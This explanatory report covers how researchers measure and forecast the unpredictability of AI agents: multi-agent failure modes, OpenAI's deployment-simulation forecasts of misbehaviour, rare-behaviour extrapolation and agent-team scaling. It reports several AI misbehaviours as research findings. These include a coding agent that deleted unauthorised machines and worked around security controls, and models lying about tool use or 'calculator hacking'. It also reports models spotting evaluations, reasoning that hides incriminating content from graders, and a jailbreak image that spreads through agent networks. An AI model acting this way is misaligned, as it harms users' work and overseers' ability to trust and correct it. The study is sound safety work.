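# Measuring and forecasting the unpredictability of AI agents as their use grows

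## What makes a system of AI agents unpredictable

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser, a payment service or a company database, with little human direction. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of model that runs chatbots. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "agent" only for the more autonomous and goal-directed AI systems, though the line between these and ordinary AI software is not always clear.

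Suppose someone asks an agent to book a table for four on Friday night. The agent picks a restaurant and sends a request, and the restaurant's own booking agent answers. These two agents form a multi-agent system, which means two or more agents whose actions or messages affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. All the booking agents at work in the city that evening make up a population, a large group considered as a whole. A population can produce results that nobody would guess from watching one booking, even when every agent serves its own customer sensibly. For example, if many agents each hold tables at three restaurants and drop two of them at six o'clock, restaurants that looked full at noon are half empty at eight, and their booking agents may start to overbook in response.

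Unpredictability can mean how far outcomes differ from the best available forecast, or how much they vary between repeated runs from the same start. A system can be unpredictable in one sense but not the other. For example, a program that gives the same wrong answer every time doesn't vary between runs, but it still surprises a user who expected the right answer.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a framework paper from researchers in Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, gives the forecasting sense a formula. In simplified notation:

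Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], taken over all forecasters p̂ in a family F with budget b

Here v is what happened (1 if the agent succeeded, 0 if it failed), p̂ is the probability of success that the forecaster gave beforehand, and S is a penalty for being wrong. A common penalty is the Brier score, the squared gap between p̂ and v. Q is the smallest average penalty that any forecaster in the family can achieve with the data, computing power and time that the budget allows. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.7 before every toss and still has an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which studying more past tosses can't reduce.

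Unpredictability, on this definition, depends on the forecaster as well as the agent, so a better forecaster can lower it without any change to the agent. A low value does not mean the agent performs well, since an agent that always fails has a Q of zero.

### Chance, ignorance and interaction

Some of the variation in results comes from chance within each run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tasks five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one covering general research with web pages and files and the other simulating an airline service desk. Where possible, they set the "temperature" to zero, which switches off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words. Results still varied, for reasons such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers.

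Their measure of consistency for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Averaged over tasks, every model scored low, and larger models often did no better than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of reaching a solution. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The evidence is limited to two benchmarks with one software setup each, and the reasoning models ran at their default settings, so ordinary sampling may explain part of their variation. Still, the results show that an agent can behave differently from run to run when given the same instructions.

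Rabanser and colleagues distinguish consistency from predictability, by which they mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent that succeeds at random on 70% of attempts and reports 70% confidence each time is inconsistent but perfectly calibrated.

Ignorance also makes a system unpredictable, but more testing can remove it. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, use the standard terms "epistemic error" for error that comes from lack of knowledge and could in theory disappear, and "aleatoric error" for randomness that no research will ever capture. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates epistemic error with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One system's results depend on how winding the road is, another's depend on fog, and two more depend on both. The last two show no pattern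 that a simple model can find. A passenger who knows only the average cannot tell these cars apart, but for some of them, checking the route on a map would be enough to decide whether to ride.

The same paper reports a real case, a contest in which AI agents had to navigate simulated environments. A forecast based only on the average success rate of all entrants had a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own average lowered the score to 0.176, and adding the features of each task lowered it to 0.148, even though the agents had not changed.

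Errors caused by chance and errors caused by ignorance look alike from outside, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from each. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) faced this problem with people rather than agents in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, which used 852 million tweets to forecast how often Twitter users would pass on a link. Features of the content explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Basic facts about the person posting explained close to 20%. Adding that person's past success raised the figure to 42%, or 48% on a subset with complete data, and the models did no better than that. Past success alone did almost as well as all the features together, which the researchers took as a sign of randomness in the process itself.

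That reading is plausible, but a plateau shows only that these features and models no longer improve the forecasts, and Martin and colleagues acknowledge that better ones may be found. In their simulations, forecasts could be much more accurate with perfect knowledge of an artificial network, but small errors in estimating each item's quality were enough to spoil them. Some uncertainty may therefore persist in practice even if better information could remove it in principle.

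A system of agents can also be unpredictable because of how the agents interact. According to *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (2015), "even the perfect knowledge of all individual component properties" may not be enough to predict what happens when the components interact. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. They trained one copy on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes (5%). The specialised models failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%), although each had learned a workable rule.

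The blockage seems to be another case of ignorance, since anyone who had read both rulebooks would have foreseen it. Interaction still deserves its own heading because a tester could run either car alone for years and never see the fault. Chance also makes interaction harder to predict, because one agent's accidental choice becomes the next agent's input. *FuturICT* (2011), a plan for modelling social systems, made a similar division into situational context, interaction effects and random events well before language-model agents existed.

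### The level and the quantity

A model can predict a system's average behavior well but its individual outcomes poorly. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter model whose predicted cascade sizes matched the real ones almost perfectly on average (R², the share of variation explained, was about 0.98). For individual cascades, its R² was only about 0.34. In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) describe this as a common result of interaction, which can amplify or damp a stimulus, making the response to any single stimulus unpredictable even when the overall statistical law holds. Daniel Trusilo similarly argues in the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense* that a single drone may become harder to predict as its swarm becomes more reliable at its task. His argument is based on design, and he offers no flight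 data to support it.

The average behavior of many agents is stable when their errors are independent. Suppose 10,000 agents each make a mistake on 10% of tasks. If their mistakes are independent and each agent does one task, they will make about 1,000 errors, with a standard deviation of 30. If they share a slight weakness, so that the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.01, the expected number is still 1,000 and no single agent is harder to forecast, but the standard deviation rises to about 300.

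A system can also be hard to predict even when its parts are easy to predict. Drivers brake when the car in front brakes, and this simple rule produces what Xu and colleagues call phantom traffic jams, which form and dissolve without an accident or roadworks to explain them. Choosing the right level of description still helps, since models of traffic flow can describe congestion without information about individual drivers.

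Which aspects of an agent's behavior are unpredictable matters as much as how unpredictable they are. A firm that asks an agent for a marketing speech wants wording it could not have foreseen, but it also wants to predict whether the speech will offend anyone. For this reason, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends forecasting "validity indicators" such as safety, correctness or cost, rather than everything the agent will do. It also recommends that forecasters state their granularity (one task, a batch or a whole market) and their horizon (how far ahead they are forecasting).

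An average can be the wrong measure when rare failures are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score well.

### What wider use changes

As agents are used more, rare failures happen more often, even if the agents stay the same. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks will happen about every hundred days at 10,000 tasks a day, and about ten times a day at ten million. A trial of 10,000 tasks before release would have had about a 1% chance of revealing it, so developers need ways to estimate the rate of rare failures from small samples.

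The number of possible encounters grows faster than the number of agents. Among N agents there are N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs:

| Agents | Possible pairs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion |

These figures are upper limits, because most pairs of agents will never interact. If the million agents all run on 15 underlying models, there are only 105 pairs of different models, which a laboratory could test. But agents on the same model still differ in their instructions, tools and memory, and some problems may arise only when three or even thirty agents interact, so testing pairs of models covers only some of the possible interactions.

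People also tend to check agents' work less at the same time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work. Without that review, the same agent may be unacceptable.

Agents also increasingly act in environments shaped by other agents. A developer may test a shopping agent on prices, reviews and messages written by people, but a year later much of what it reads may come from software. Hammond and colleagues expect networks of agents to be faster and more densely connected than human networks, and larger because software is easy to copy. In such networks, other agents' behaviour is a main cause of distributional shift, the gap between the conditions under which a system learned and those under which it works. The gap persists because developers keep revising their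 agents in response to other agents.

### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the possible failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal, as with the two driving models. Conflict is failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and collusion is unwanted cooperation, for instance between sellers who should compete. The paper also identifies seven risk factors for these failures. Five are private information, selection pressures that favour bad traits, difficulty in making trustworthy commitments, goals or abilities that exist only at the level of the group, and new openings for attackers. The other two, network effects and destabilising dynamics, are the most relevant to forecasting.

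The factors overlap and have no probabilities attached, so the list cannot be used to estimate how likely any failure is. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) derives a separate catalogue, partly from imagined scenarios in an electricity grid and a welfare system, which has the same limitation.

Network effects arise from who is connected to whom. To show how errors travel, Hammond and colleagues took 100 news articles, used GPT-4 to write ten factual questions about each, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite every article repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions from the new text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of four or five percentage points per step, which a test of a single rewrite might well miss. The experiment probably overstates how much falsehood spreads,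 because a humorous version for teenagers can omit a fact without getting it wrong. Current models may also do better, but their errors would still compound over repeated rewrites.

Deliberate corruption can spread much faster. The report cites Gu and colleagues, who placed one doctored image among up to a million simulated agents. The image carried a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its safety rules, and it spread through the agents' routine exchanges. The number of steps it took to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, for example, the jailbreak would reach a million agents in about twenty steps.

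Agents in a network can also fail together even if nothing passes between them. Training a leading model is so expensive that many agents are likely to run on a few similar models and share their blind spots. Those shared blind spots would create the kind of small correlation described above for the 10,000 agents. Using a variety of models should help, although the driving experiment showed that agents can also get in each other's way because they differ.

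Destabilising dynamics arise when agents adapt to one another. Classical game theory is used to find equilibria, states in which no agent gains by changing its strategy on its own, and to judge whether they are good ones. Hammond and colleagues treat strategies as quantities that change over time, which raises the prior question of whether they settle at all. For example, in Q-learning, a standard method, an agent keeps updating its estimate of how much reward each action brings. A single Q-learning agent in a stable environment will find the best policy under modest conditions. When several agents with partly conflicting goals learn together, their strategies may cycle forever, because each agent's best action depends on what the others are currently doing.

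Such cycles can undermine a carefully designed system. A second-price auction, for example, is designed to make honest bidding the best strategy by charging the winner the second-highest bid. The report cites research in which automated bidders, each adjusting to the others, never settled on bidding their true valuations. In another case, a small change in how often learning agents experimented altered the number and stability of the equilibria in a game, an abrupt shift that physicists would call a phase transition. Feedback loops also make systems unpredictable, and they are worse at machine speed because people have less time to intervene.

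It is uncertain how much of this applies to agents now in use. Most of the evidence comes from small abstract games with simple learning rules, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic behaviour (extreme sensitivity to the starting point) in the leading AI systems of 2025. Language-model agents often keep their internal parameters fixed while they work, but they still respond to what they read and their developers replace them often, so some adaptation continues.

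Anyone who has to approve, insure or regulate such agents therefore faces three questions. The first is what a developer can forecast before deployment, for which quantity and how far ahead. The second is what simulation and monitoring reveal. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments, because a simulated crowd that is simple enough to analyse may behave differently from the real one. The third is how to assess a whole economy in which agents make many of the decisions. In a laboratory, researchers can compare a hundred replicate worlds, which are separate runs with the same agents, rules and starting point. Because an economy runs only once, its assessors have to compare firms, regions or years that also differ in other ways.

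## Forecasting one model's misbehaviour before release

The simplest forecast a developer can make is how often a single model will misbehave once the public is using it. Tests before release usually rely on difficult or hostile prompts. These are good at exposing weaknesses, but because they are picked to cause failures, the failure rate on them is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried a more direct approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations that people had with an existing ChatGPT model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. To score their forecasts, they also counted misbehaviour in the newer model's live traffic after release.

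### Replaying real conversations

The researchers call their method deployment simulation. It starts with a uniform random sample of user messages from recent traffic. For each message, they keep the conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest. For example, a user might ask GPT-5.2 about a tax form, read the answer, and then ask whether the rule had changed since last year. If the second question is sampled, the researchers keep the earlier exchange and remove GPT-5.2's second answer. GPT-5.4, the candidate for release, then writes its own answer in a setting that imitates the live product.

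Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The team adds any important finds to its list of known categories and freezes a grading procedure for each category. In this study, the procedure was a written instruction to another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, to decide whether the final reply showed that misbehaviour. The misbehaviour rate is the share of replies that the grader marks, and the team uses the rate in the simulation directly as its forecast. After release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real replies and compares the two rates.

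Freezing the graders matters because a grader that became stricter between the two counts would make misbehaviour appear to rise even if the model had behaved exactly as forecast. But freezing doesn't correct the graders' errors. If a grader misses half of all lies about tool use both before and after release, the forecast can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches the rate later observed, while both rates are half the true one.

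The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of them came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the three earlier models. Of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, 11 were kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment and help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception or evasion, such as inventing the output of a tool or claiming to work in the background.

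Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Models can often tell when they are being evaluated, and if a model behaves well only then, a forecast based on evaluations would underestimate its misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 a mixture of conversations and asked it to pick out the evaluations. According to OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the model labelled at least 98.9% of the conventional test runs as evaluations, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

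### How the forecasts did

When deciding whether to release a model, a developer first wants to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's older "Challenging Prompts" test, which uses real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour and covers nine categories of disallowed content. Over three successive releases, a category's observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%) and the older test in 7 (54%).

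That gap is impressive, but it rests on 13 cases. Three of the older test's six misses concern extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so the test could not indicate a direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 cases and the older test in 7 out of 10. The simulation also covers categories that have no older test. Across all tracked categories, it correctly predicted the direction of these larger changes 84% of the time.

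The forecasts of actual rates were also fairly close. Across 60 pairs of category and release, most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the observed rate, and the correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

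The correlation is less informative than it looks. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. On the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

Repeating the last model's rates was, in fact, the rival that the simulation failed to beat. Williams and colleagues had preregistered their comparison, meaning that they filed the hypotheses and the scoring method publicly in advance. The score for each category was the binomial negative log-likelihood per reply:

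L = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies in the sample and K is the number that the grader marked. Lower scores are better, and the score is lowest when p equals the observed rate K/N. The simulation did better than "no change" in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, and a value below 0.05 would have counted as support for the simulation.

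A few categories largely decided that average, because a large error in a common behaviour costs more than the same proportional error in a rare one. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for some of the best and worst forecasts:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
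| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best on lying about tools, where the rate tripled, almost exactly as predicted. But it predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall sharply, and that rate rose. Without that one category, the simulation would have had the better average score.

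The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. It also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate, when the behaviour in fact became three times as common. A developer who relied on the forecast would have dismissed the problem. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

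They defend the method by pointing out that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. Where the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer than the old rate in 8 of 11 categories. Where the rate changed by less, the estimate was closer in only 3 of 9. This is a reasonable point, since developers most need to know about large changes, but the result partly follows from dividing the categories by how much their rates changed. A forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories picked because their rates changed, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

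The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The April forecasts, which are the main ones, were therefore made without knowledge of the results but after deployment. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either rival method. The April forecasts did beat the Challenging Prompts estimates, but the team later found a mistake that had made those estimates too weak. Correcting it raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047, and because the team made the correction after seeing the outcomes, it does not present this result as confirmation.

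### The forecast of nothing new

The third preregistered hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies in ChatGPT. The audit of real conversations after release found none above that rate.

The strength of this result depends on how the team chose the threshold. They assumed the audit would catch any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten new behaviours to find, the chance of missing at least one of them for lack of examples is therefore at most 5%.

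The weakest assumption is that ten examples of a behaviour are always enough for the audit to detect it. The only evidence for this comes from calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, it found the behaviour. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1's traffic, so it was probably easy to find. The audit could still have missed a subtle behaviour that occurred 20 times in 700,000 conversations.

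### Where the errors came from

A simulation of this kind can go wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by running an extra simulation in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own live traffic. Because the model and the mix of conversations are the same as in live use, any gap between the simulated and live rates, beyond sampling noise, must come from differences between the simulated and real environments. The gap between GPT-5.4's simulated rates on its own openings and on GPT-5.2's openings shows the effect of the change in conversations.

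For example, suppose GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies to GPT-5.2's openings, 12 of every 100,000 replies to its own, and 30 of every 100,000 live replies. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 2.5, which multiply to the threefold error. One change can also raise the rate while the other lowers it, so a forecast is sometimes accurate only because two errors cancel.

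The environment caused more of the largest errors than the change in conversations did, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it.

This is encouraging for the method, since engineers can improve a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will ask next month. But the finding comes from successive models in one product. A release that lets people do something quite new could change the conversations far more, and old conversation openings would include few examples of the new use.

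The choice of weeks matters too. In the earlier releases, the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which makes the comparison less clear. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent traffic, which they had not done for these forecasts. They also forecast only a short way ahead, measuring GPT-5.4's behaviour from the seventh to the twenty-first day after release.

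OpenAI has since used the method for other launches. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that family of models, compares a simulation of the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with one of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Comparing two simulations should cancel any fault that affects both equally. For instance, if the simulator halves every rate, the ratio between the two models is still correct. On this basis, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses on mental health would fall by about the same proportion. OpenAI did not correct its significance test for the number of categories, and at the significance level it used, up to two categories in 20 would appear to change by chance alone.

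The company also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, which suggests that the simulator has improved. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it published at GPT-5.5's launch, because it had changed the simulation too much since then. If the method changes with every release, even for the better, the record of checked forecasts will not grow. The blind test on GPT-5.4 is still the best evidence of how well the method works.

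### Replaying the work of agents

Most of the evidence so far concerns chat. An agent's session is harder to replay because each step depends on the state of the world outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and contact other machines. Recreating those systems as they were at the time is often impossible, and running an unreleased model on the live systems would risk the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

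Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. When the agent under test ran a command, the second model generated a plausible response. The researchers gave this model the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The original record was useful for reproducing accidents such as a failed connection, which often set off misbehaviour. It helped less when the agent under test took different steps from those recorded.

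To measure realism, the researchers showed another model one real and one simulated ending of the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The judge was a version of GPT-5.4, and the researchers had tuned the simulator against it over several rounds, so a different judge might identify the real ending more often. In the GPT-5.6 tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, it picked the simulated ending 42% of the time.

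A convincing simulation must also produce accurate rates of misbehaviour, and there is less published evidence on this. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously overreached more often than GPT-5.5, for example by deleting data without asking or working around security controls. OpenAI says that its monitoring of real internal use then found similar increases. In one real case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it substituted three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that work on one of the machines may have been lost.

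The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by contrast, forecast less misbehaviour from OpenAI's next flagship. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. OpenAI's graders for misaligned behaviour have relied on that reasoning. If the grader in this simulation did too, some of the fall in flags may be because misbehaviour became harder to see.

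### Behaviours too rare to sample

A simulation can only count behaviours that occur in it. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction r of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent replies is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A 95% chance requires about 3/r replies. For a behaviour with a rate of 0.003%, that is 3/0.00003, or about 100,000 replies.

Seeing a behaviour once is enough to prove that it exists, but not to estimate its rate. For that a developer might want about 100 examples, which give a standard error of roughly 10%:

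| True rate | Replies for a 95% chance of one example | Replies for about 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 3.3 million |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 20 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |

OpenAI says the lowest frequency its simulation could be expected to measure is 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

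*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a small sample by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the five-hundredth try. Measuring the probabilities distinguishes a prompt with a probability of one in a hundred from one with a probability of one in a billion, whereas a test that records only whether the model misbehaved would treat them as the same, because the model will usually pass on both.

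Most of the danger usually lies in the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and larger samples contain more extreme prompts. The method extrapolates how fast the extremes grow. First it converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, shows that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. If S is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then far enough into the tail

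ln S = aψ + b

which is a straight line. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score to expect from the worst of n prompts.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.001 and the top 0.1% have at least 0.01. At these two points, −ln p is about 6.9 and 4.6, so each tenfold step into the tail multiplies it by about two thirds if the straight line continues. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.05, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.13, much higher than for any prompt in the test.

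Besides the worst prompt, they forecast the share of prompts whose probability of producing the behaviour exceeds a chosen threshold. They also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when each gets a single answer. Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If 10,000 prompts each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

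Their main test concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model with its refusal training removed wrote 100,000 prompts designed to extract the information from Claude models of the time. The researchers made forecasts from small subsets and checked them against the rest. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% over all combinations of sample sizes.

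The Gumbel method's forecasts had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten across all settings, or a factor of about 50, although many of the probabilities were so tiny that the absolute errors were small. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. That difference may matter more for safety than the average error, because an underestimate falsely reassures developers.

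Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key ingredient or technique. They focused on cases where the worst prompt's rate rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the larger set, and the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. The method also worked reasonably well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, though a model's answer may not match what it does in a real task.

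The largest forecast covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test behind it. Extending the line to the billions of requests that popular models receive goes much further, and nobody can check the result by running that many tests. Jones and colleagues also drew their test prompts and their "deployment" prompts from the same source. Real attackers change their methods when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model, so the extremes in real traffic may not follow the line. Deployment simulation could help by supplying realistic prompts. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations likely to cause trouble and then correcting the estimated rates for the oversampling, but they note that this too would fail if a new feature created dangers that don't appear in old conversations.

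### One model, one reply

Deployment simulation and tail extrapolation both forecast how a single model responds to a given input, which is only part of what matters for an agent. The main OpenAI study excluded traffic from business accounts, Codex and the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models, so it missed much of the traffic in which the models act as agents. It also excluded conversations with attached files. The study graded what the model wrote, so its rates may not match how often harm reaches a user, which also depends on the safeguards around the model.

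OpenAI built both the models and the graders, and outsiders cannot see the private conversations. They can instead replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these, the average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with recent private data. The replay correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. This check is rough, but outsiders can run it without OpenAI's permission to use its logs. They would also have to grade misaligned behaviour without seeing the models' chain of thought. Withholding it raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1 in the same test, though the difference was not statistically significant.

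The simulation also stops after one reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates for chat, perhaps because the graders assess one reply at a time. Later turns matter more when an agent negotiates with another agent. Suppose a new booking agent haggles harder than the old one. The restaurants' agents would respond differently, perhaps by holding back tables or demanding deposits, and the new agent would have to deal with responses that don't appear in the old agent's conversations. A language model could simulate the restaurants' agents, as it simulated the tools for Codex, but someone would have to show that they react as the real ones do.

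## Predicting how a designed team of agents will perform

Developers often split a job among several agents, for instance one that plans, three that search and one that checks the result. Such a team should be the easiest kind of multi-agent system to forecast, because one developer chooses its members, their task and which agents can message which others. Before paying for a team, the developer will want to know whether it would outperform a single agent.

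In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to use an equation to predict how well a team of agents will perform. The first version covered 180 combinations of model, team design and benchmark. The latest version, from April 2026, covers 260, but its equation fits the data much less well. A Google blog post from January, Kim and Liu's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (2026), still gives the older figures.

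### Five designs on one budget

The study compares a single agent with four kinds of team. The success rates below are averages over the first version's four benchmarks.

| Design | How it works | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% |
| Independent | Three agents work without contact, and the system combines their results at the end | 37.0% |
| Centralised | A coordinator gives work to three agents and reviews what they send back | 46.3% |
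| Decentralised | Three agents debate directly over several rounds | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs the agents, who can also message one another | 45.2% |

The original benchmarks cover questions for a junior financial analyst (Finance Agent), searches across many websites (BrowseComp-Plus), office chores such as managing email and calendars (WorkBench), and making objects in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft). The revision adds software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) and command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench), with only 20 tasks from each. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

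A team can look better than one agent only because it uses more computing power. Kim and colleagues therefore gave every design the same tools and matched the total reasoning budget, at an average of 4,800 tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. Agents in a team had to share that budget and use part of it for messages. The matching may be incomplete, since Kim and colleagues also report that the single agent had five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the hybrid team. The two designs had nearly equal success rates, so the gap could not be that large if they had used the same number of tokens.

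The averages hide very large differences between tasks. On Finance Agent, the centralised team solved 63.1% of tasks and the single agent 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, the independent team solved 17.0% and the single agent 56.8%, a relative loss of 70.0%. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. In Finance Agent, one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. In PlanCraft, each step changes the materials available for the next, so splitting the work mostly adds messages between agents.

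Teams also helped less where a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues put the threshold at a single-agent success rate of about 45%, and on the two added benchmarks this rule held for 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs. GPT-5-nano fixed 5% of the software faults working alone and 35% in a centralised team, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 70% to 55%. Each of these results comes from 20 tasks, so the percentages are uncertain by about 20 points either way.

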